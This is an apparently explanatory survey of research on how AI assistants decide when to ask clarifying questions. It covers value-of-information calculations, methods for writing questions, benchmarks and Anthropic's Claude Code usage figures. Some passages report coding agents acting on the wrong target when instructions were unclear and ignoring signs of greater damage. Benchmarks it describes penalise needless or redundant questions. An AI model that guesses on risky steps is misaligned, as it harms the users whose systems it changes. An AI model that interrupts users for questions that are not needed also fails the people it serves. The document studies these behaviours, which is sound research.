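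A model judge makes different kinds of mistakes from people. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in one test, towards the low end of how often people agree with one another. But it never called a tie or declined to answer, and it was set up to avoid randomness, so it would give the same pair essentially the same verdict every time. Its mistakes are therefore consistent biases that the language model can learn. Oh and colleagues used weaker and stronger judges to test how much such biases matter, but this can't show what happens when annotators guess, tire or change their minds.

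Human error would probably make close pairs less useful but have little effect on pairs with a large gap. The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB over rules that pick close pairs might therefore be larger when people give the answers. But there is less reason to pay people for answers that a reward model can already predict.

Robotics offers some evidence on noisy answers. In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons that were uncertain, varied and relevant to the robot's current behaviour. In walking and object-handling tasks, their method could outperform earlier ones with the same number of questions, and they report that it was robust to "possibly irrational teachers".

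## How should an assistant decide when to question its user?

An assistant should question its user when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. A user's answer usually affects only the job at hand, whereas an annotator's answers train a model that may serve many people for years. Many questions that would teach the assistant something are therefore not worth interrupting the user to ask.

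### What an answer is worth

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to delete the old customer records. "Old" could mean records created more than a year ago or records that nobody has opened for a year, and the assistant puts the chance of the first reading at 70%. Deleting the right records is worth 10 points, and deleting the wrong ones is worth 0 because there is a backup. Answering a question takes the user's time and attention, so each question subtracts 2 points.

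If the assistant acts now, it will go with the first reading and can expect 7 points. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, it can expect 10. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information:

value of information = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

Here it is 3 points, more than the cost of 2, so the assistant should ask.

Now suppose the user misreads such questions and answers wrongly 20% of the time. An assistant that follows the answer will be right 80% of the time and can expect 8 points. The value of information falls to 1 point, and the assistant should act without asking. The table gives the expected points, before subtracting the cost of the question, for three levels of confidence in the first reading:

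| Confidence in the first reading | Act now | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 9 |

In the last row, the unreliable user's answer is worth nothing. Even if the user chose the second reading, the assistant would still be 69% sure of the first, so neither answer would change what it does. The question still has an information gain of 0.10 bits, which is why information gain alone can't tell an assistant when to stop asking. An assistant that took every answer as true would do worse by asking, with 8 points instead of 9. (Few users would put up with an assistant that ignored their reply, so a surprising answer is a good reason to show them which records are about to go.)

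The stakes matter as much as the uncertainty. If the right result were worth 100 points, the unreliable answer in the middle row would be worth 10, and a question with a 2-point penalty would be well worth asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an assistant around this rule. A language model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts the possible answers and estimates how good its best action would be after each one. The assistant asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking it, and acts when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

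The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, naming the right animal was worth 1 point and naming the right disease 10. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with various penalties per question.

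They describe the method as parameter-free, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each result. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early, like the stopping rule for robots.

### Writing the questions

An assistant has no pool of ready-made questions, so a language model has to write them. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspected that models are better at solving a problem than at seeing which question would clarify it. Their method therefore starts from solutions:

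1. The model writes a varied set of solutions that all fit the request.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the second-largest number in a list. Given the list 5, 5, 3, some candidate programs will return 5 and others will return 3. Asking the user what the program should return for that list would distinguish between them. Asking about 1, 2, 3 would not, because every candidate returns 2.

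On 48 programming tasks, four questions chosen this way led to more accurate programs than four that the model simply made up. The advantage was smaller for the more capable of the two OpenAI models tested, and both are now old. The answers came from running a correct program, so they were never wrong. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but left such replies out of the method for simplicity.

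*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) allows for uncertain answers by choosing the question with the highest information gain. In its example, a game of 20 Questions about a famous person, "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" both have unpredictable answers, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89 bits. But someone who knew the person's identity could nearly always answer the first question and could only guess at the second, so the information gains are 0.80 and 0.01 bits.

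The method also checks every guess against all the earlier answers. Left to itself, a language model often suggests people who don't fit what it has already heard. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the right answer by the end of the game, over 100 games per category:

| | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes up its own questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
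| Most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without checking guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The checking contributed at least as much as the choice of question. In a second test, the model asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by information gain again led to better recommendations, while choosing them by entropy worked no better than letting the model make up its own questions. In both tests, language models answered the questions in place of people.

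*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 388 people. GPT-4 spent up to five minutes asking some participants which articles they liked, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. It then predicted their answers to new cases. Other participants wrote down their preferences or labelled examples instead.

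Yes-or-no questions from GPT-4 led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three subjects, though the difference in moral reasoning could have been due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions also beat labelling, even when an active learner had picked a varied selection to label. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. But they had set the time aside, so the study doesn't measure how disruptive questions are to someone in the middle of other work.

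### Do models ask when they should?

Questions can make an enormous difference when a request leaves things out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, turned 100 real software jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into tests for coding agents, which are assistants that write and run programs on their own. The agent gets an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then has to build the software without further help. The table shows how often two of the weaker models delivered software that passed every test:

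| | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the jobs after asking questions. Even after receiving a requirement in full, agents described it wrongly 3–6% of the time, depending on the model.

*SWE-Clar* measures how well models ask questions, but it provides little evidence about how well they decide when to ask, because the instructions required them to clarify important details and there was no penalty for asking.

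A test of judgement also needs clear requests, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the vague ones and be wrong about every clear one. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3, a public collection. Across vague and clear instructions together, it made the right decision 83.95% of the time. In the same comparison, methods that asked at similar rates sometimes differed a lot in how often they were right.

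Other recent tests penalise needless questions directly. *CONTRA* (2026) tests a method for choosing clarifying questions on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks from the ClarifyCodeBench benchmark. Any question about a complete task counts as an error. *ClarEval* (2026) takes marks off for redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

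*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 families of tasks in running computer systems. It varied how clearly the instruction stated the aim and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the target was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake would do more damage only weakly affected what the agents did. Under the value-of-information rule, the effect should have been strong, because a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm.

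### How often do deployed agents ask?

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

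Many of these stops had little to do with an unclear request:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A sensible rule would have an assistant ask more on harder tasks, but the figures can't show whether the questions were worth asking. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that product features may affect the rate. Another limitation is that Claude did the classifying. Claude may also have failed to ask some useful questions. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and some of them might have preferred an earlier question.

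A wrong guess may often do little harm. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that can undo its work can guess more often and save its questions for the few steps it can't reverse.

The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have changed a lot since.

### What simulated users hide

Most tests of clarifying questions use a language model in place of the user, because testing with people is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works. The researchers had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The customer-service agent was the same throughout.

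The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Simulated customers tended to open with a full name, an email address and an order number, whereas a person might give a first name and ask for help with a return. People's messages were also more often short (29%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o) and less often polite (15%, compared with 49%).

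A simulated user can distort a test of an assistant's questioning. If it gives all its information without being asked, questions look unnecessary, and if it answers every question fully, they look more valuable than they are.

Simulators are also a poor guide to how much questions annoy people. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customers' questionnaire, it gave higher ratings than people did for how natural the conversations were and for willingness to use the agent again. In a small trial, instructing a simulator to behave more like a person, based on the study's own findings, brought some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

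Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the simulator changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Testing with simulated users inflated the agent's measured performance on moderately difficult tasks and lowered it on the hardest ones. Simulated users were least representative of speakers of Indian English and African American English.

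The human participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were easier to serve than many real users because they worked from a written description of what they wanted and had no reason to change it. Real clients have to work out what they want, and they change their minds. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, on average about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when an agent that asks all its questions at the start would already be building. *SWE-Clar*'s simulated client starts with a complete, fixed list of requirements, and a second model checks its replies for mistakes before the agent sees them.

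### Allowing for unreliable replies

The value-of-information rule can account for unreliable replies if the assistant predicts how often they will be wrong, which was 20% of the time in the example of the old records. Both Dong et al. and Choudhury et al. get this rate by having a language model predict what a user would say. If those predictions resemble the replies of simulated users, the assistant will expect clearer replies than it gets, and will probably ask too many questions and trust the answers too much.

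Choudhury and colleagues also allow for unreliable replies more fully when choosing a question than when using the answer. Their program discards any guess under which an earlier answer would be too unlikely, so one mistaken reply can rule out the truth. If a person answers 5% of questions wrongly, 64% of twenty-question games contain at least one mistake. Lowering a guess's weight instead of discarding it would let later answers bring it back, as in the noisy search for a threshold. Their method kept its advantage when a different language model gave the answers, which is a mild test of unexpected replies.

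Some users accept whatever the assistant suggests, as the crowd workers did with GPT-4's labels. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident in one of two readings of a request and asks, "Do you mean records created more than a year ago?" Users who mean that always say "yes", but users who mean the other reading also say "yes" 40% of the time. A "yes" then raises the assistant's confidence only to 85%, while a "no" shows that the user means the other reading. Naming both readings in the question would push the user less towards either.

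Asking people about specific cases can reveal answers they would not stand by. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with written descriptions like this than with no information, though the difference could have been due to chance. Its predictions improved significantly when it instead made up addresses and asked whether each was acceptable.
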